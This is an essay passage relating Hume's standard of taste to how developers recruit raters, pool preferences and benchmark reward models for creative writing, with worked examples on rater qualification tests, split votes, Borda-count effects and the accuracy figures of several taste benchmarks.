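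Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, advise against exhaustive definitions of ideas that people recognize without being able to define, which probably include unity. Their advice is relevant to developers who accept the property account, who may want to define each feature so strictly that raters can't disagree. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence that did this. Its raters agreed well, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. To reduce careless errors, Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds, short sessions and pilot studies.

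Developers who want ideal judges often recruit by credentials. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose writers from leading creative-writing programmes to compare human and AI excerpts, because they reasoned that a good writer is also likely to be a good reader. They note that 17 of the 20 young authors on a 2010 *New Yorker* list had the same kind of degree. But this shows only that the magazine's editors admire such writers. If the editors' admiration is what qualifies these writers as judges, we need a reason to trust the editors, which is the same circularity that Hume's account faces.

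### A qualifying test with planted flaws

A developer can avoid the circle by testing raters on something that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. For example, the developer could take 20 stories and put a mistake in ten of them. In one, a woman wraps two mugs in the kitchen and finds three on the last page. In another, a character mentions a phone call that hasn't happened yet. Raters then have to say which stories contain a mistake and point to it.

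The other ten stories are left intact to identify raters who find fault with everything. Suppose Ann flags eight of the damaged stories and one intact story, while Ben flags all ten damaged stories and nine intact ones. Ben found more of the flaws, but only because he flagged nearly everything. Subtracting each rater's false-alarm rate from their hit rate gives Ann 0.7 and Ben 0.1.

The developer plants flaws in a story and checks whether raters find them, as if someone had deliberately dropped the key into the cask in Hume's story about the wine. Since the developer knows where the flaws are, the test doesn't require a list of good stories or good judges. It measures attention and some of what Hume called good sense. The developer could test for prejudice by showing a rater the same story months later under a different author's name.

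A rater can pass and still be a poor judge of stories. Copy-editors would do well because the test rewards noticing mistakes rather than recognizing what is good. Almost anyone would accept the test's mistakes as mistakes once they were pointed out, but people can still disagree about the ornate and plain stories when neither contains a mistake. The two skills can also differ in reward models, which scored near chance on error-free pairs. *Beyond Correctness* attributes this to their having mostly learned to detect errors. Individual models' accuracy also ranged from 18.2% to 81.8% across genres. If people vary in a similar way, a rater who qualifies on ghost stories may need a separate test for comedy.

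A harder test would remove a merit instead of adding a flaw. The developer could delete the sentence about the mugs, so that the ending still makes sense but nothing prepares for it, and ask raters which version is better. But this assumes that the preparation is a merit, which brings back some of the circularity.

The developer might also want to give better raters more weight. If a rater gives the right answer with probability p, and raters make their errors independently, the best weight for that rater's vote is

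log(p/(1 − p))

A rater who is right 90% of the time then counts about 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. However, planted flaws can only be used to estimate p for finding flaws. Using the same p to weight judgments about which of two sound stories is better assumes that raters who are good at finding flaws are also good at making those judgments. The formula doesn't apply on the audience account, because there is no right answer.

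### When the raters split in half

Suppose half of the raters choose the ornate story, A, over the plain story, B, with probability 0.9, and the other half choose A with probability 0.1. The pooled probability P of choosing A is 0.5, so the difference in scores under the Bradley–Terry formula, log(P/(1 − P)), is 0. Votes from the first half alone would put A 2.2 points ahead, and votes from the second half alone would put it 2.2 points behind. The difference would also be 0 if no rater had a preference and all of them guessed.

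Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases, however many votes the developer collects. To tell them apart, the developer also needs to ask the same people again and let them answer "no preference". In the split case, a rater gives different answers on two occasions 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), while two different raters disagree half the time.

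| Possible explanation | Votes for A | Two raters disagree | One rater changes their answer | "No preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups have opposite tastes | 50% | 50% | 18% | 0% |
| Everyone's preference varies with their mood | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking 100 raters twice would be enough to tell 18% from 50%. But the calculation assumes that raters don't remember their first answers. People who do may repeat them to seem consistent, which would make a passing mood look like a settled taste.

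Even a lasting split can come from a repeated mistake, so what the developer should do about it depends on the account.

On the ideal-judge account, the developer would find out whether one group reads better than the other. All the raters could take the planted-flaw test, then reread both stories with a note about the mugs. Suppose that 80% of those who qualify belong to the group that prefers B. Qualified raters would then choose A with probability 0.26, and B would lead by about 1 point. If qualified raters were still evenly split, the developer would have to accept, as Hume did with Ovid and Horace, that neither preference is a mistake. A difference of 0 would then correctly mean that the stories are tied, even though individual raters still prefer one or the other.

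On the audience account, neither group needs correcting. The developer would try to learn which group each reader belongs to, perhaps by asking. If the app gives each group its favourite, 90% of readers get the story they would have chosen, compared with 50% if everyone gets A. If everyone has to get the same story, the choice depends on how many of the actual readers resemble each group. If 70% resemble the group that prefers A, then A would win 66% of the votes.

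On the property account, an even vote is no evidence that the stories are equally good. The developer would go back to the texts and ask narrower questions, such as which images matter later in the story. Raters who preferred A because they hadn't noticed the mugs would be mistaken. But the two groups might agree about every feature and still disagree about whether vividness matters more than unity. The developer would then have to choose the weights, since more questions about the features wouldn't help.

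### Pooling three or more stories

With more than two works, pooling raters' preferences can put one first even though most raters prefer another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when raters differ, the usual training ranks works by Borda count, the average share of votes a work wins when paired with each of the others.

Suppose the developer adds C, a sloppy early draft of the plain story. Sixty raters love ornament and rank the stories A, B, C. The other 40 love plainness and rank them B, C, A.

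| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ornate | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B, plain | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C, sloppy draft | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer A to it. Without C, A would have come first. The 60 lovers of ornament could also make A win by falsely saying that they preferred C to B, which would lower B's average to 40% and raise C's to 50%. Siththaranjan and colleagues use results from voting theory to show that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

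Someone who holds the audience account might be happy with B, since nobody ranks it last. The result is hard to defend on the other two accounts, because a bad draft shouldn't affect which of two other stories is better. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that the match with Borda count holds for unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model. Developers have a limited number of comparisons, so it is harder to say which rule they are applying.

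Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model learn a range of possible scores for each work instead of a single number. A wide range could be a sign that the tie between A and B hides something, but the developer would still need to ask repeated questions to find out what.

### Whether human feedback is Hume's joint verdict

Karim writes that training models on the pooled preferences of thousands of raters is "effectively industrializing Hume's standard". This is partly right, because pooling cancels out individual quirks, as a joint verdict does.

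Hume's verdict is joint because his true judges agree. If they split evenly over A and B, they would have no joint verdict, whereas a reward model scores both stories whether or not the raters agree. Hume also required five qualities that few people have, while Karim only presumes that raters are experts in their field. A larger panel doesn't correct faults that its members share. If 60% of hurried readers miss the second mug, about 600,000 people on a panel of a million hurried readers will miss it.

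Karim's own results suggest that ordinary raters may lack the delicacy of Hume's judge, who notices every ingredient. Participants rated the models' answers for clarity, tone, prose quality, conciseness and originality, but a single factor explained 63.2% of the variation in their ratings. Karim concludes that they perceived one overall quality rather than several. The evidence is weak, though, because the answers were an economics explanation, an email to a manager and some travel advice, and the clearest answers may really have had the best prose.

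Developers could get closer to Hume's account by qualifying their raters, letting them reread, and using only the pairs on which qualified raters agree. This would be slow and leave many pairs unlabeled, so developers would lose much of their industrial scale.

### What three accuracy figures are about

*LitBench* is closest to the audience account. Fein and colleagues paired stories written for the same prompt on a Reddit forum. The winner of each pair had clearly more upvotes despite being posted later, so it couldn't have won just by being visible for longer. The longer story won about 65% of the pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. Their best models matched the votes on 78% of the test pairs, compared with 73% for the best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025).

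The 78% therefore measures how well a model predicts, without relying on length, which story this forum's users upvoted more. A strict believer in the audience account could object to correcting for length, because if these readers like longer stories, length is part of what makes a story good for them. Even other ordinary readers had rather different preferences. When 46 online workers compared new AI-written stories that the reward model had ranked best and worst, they chose the higher-ranked one only 56.4% of the time.

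Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, began with experts, as the ideal-judge account recommends. They used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, and trained their Writing Quality Reward Models to prefer the edited versions. The best model averaged 74.3% across five test sets, but the sets define "better" in different ways:

| Test set | Why one text counts as better | Accuracy |
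|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | An award-winning author wrote it, and an AI model wrote the other | 99.8% |
| Art or Artifice | Most of three experts ranked it higher | 80.6% |
| LAMP-test | Most of three professional writers ranked it higher | 72.6% |
| Style Mimic | An award-winning author wrote it, and a writing student imitating that author wrote the other | 67.3% |
| LM Arena | An online user chose it | 51.0% |

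For Synthetic Mirror and Style Mimic, the researchers assumed that the famous author's text was better, without having anyone compare the texts. A program that only detects AI writing scored 100% on Synthetic Mirror, so a high score there needn't reflect any judgment of quality. The model averages 68% on the three sets that record people's choices. In a separate check, nine professional writers ranked different versions of 100 new drafts, and their preferences matched the model's 66% of the time. That is probably the best single figure for how well the model predicts trained writers' taste.

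Fein and colleagues tested their Reddit-trained model on the same sets, and it scored about 47% on Art or Artifice and 48% on LAMP-test, no better than chance at predicting the experts' choices. The model of the experts' taste did hardly better than chance at predicting online users' choices. The kinds of text also differed, which may explain some of these failures.

The expert-trained model's developers later retrained it in a way that comes close to Hume's circle. They added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each labelled 10 out of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by writing students, each labelled 7.5. The new model gave writing by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, well above its scores for the language models in the comparison. Most of those authors were not in its training data, so it had learned something general, but what it learned could be how prizewinning prose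 usually sounds.

TasteBench, described in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), combines expert judges with a list of properties. The researchers, all from the company Chance AI, had three experts compare 250 pairs of items, including posters, brand designs, books and technical designs. Under the rubric, the experts were to judge craft, coherence and fitness for the brief, and to ignore popularity. All three agreed on 247 pairs.

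The experts agreed so well because most of the pairs were easy. The better item came first in 95.6% of pairs, so a program could score that much by always picking the first item, and one that looked for telltale words in the filenames scored 91.2%. Wu and colleagues reported both problems and shuffled the order before testing AI models. All five models then scored 100% on everything except the visual pairs, where they scored between 84% and 91%. These figures measure whether a model can tell clearly good work from clearly bad work. Wu and colleagues haven't compared the experts' choices with popularity, so we don't know whether telling the experts to ignore popularity changed any of their answers.

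Prizewinning works can also serve as a standard based on expert judgment. In *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had six image models attempt 403 design briefs based on award-winning works, and a single AI judge scored the results alongside the originals. All six models scored lower than the winners for originality, but one, ArtArk, had a higher overall average. Either ArtArk outdid the prizewinners or the AI judge rewarded something the juries didn't. The researchers host the benchmark's code under the ArtArk name, which is a further reason for caution about this result.

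### One standard, several, or one for each reader

A single standard needs the fewest votes, because every vote helps to train the same model. It makes most sense on the property account, or if qualified judges mostly agree. Its main drawback is that it hides disagreements like the one over A and B.

*The Reader is the Metric* found two types of reader, one mostly lay and one mostly expert, and several standards would suit them. Using several standards requires the developer to record who cast each vote and collect enough votes from every group. Dividing 10,000 votes among five groups leaves 2,000 for each, which makes the random error in each group's results about 2.2 times as large. Somebody also has to decide which standard applies to a new reader. Letting readers choose between sample pages is probably better than guessing from their age or education.

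A separate standard for each reader requires far more data from that reader. Chung and colleagues had each reader compare 100 pairs of passages, about 30,000 words of reading, and few customers would do that before getting their first story. Ordinary use produces much less data. In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues recorded 44,226 choices by 8,167 players of interactive story games, about five per player. Those choices show what players wanted to happen next, not which version they thought was better written. A personal standard can also limit what a reader sees, since someone who picks ornate stories in the first week may never be offered a plain one again.

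A developer can combine these options. Hardly anyone wants the number of mugs in a story to change by accident, so a single standard can cover such mistakes. For ornament and restraint, two or three standards would probably be enough at first. The app could occasionally send readers a story from outside their usual group to check that their standard still fits.
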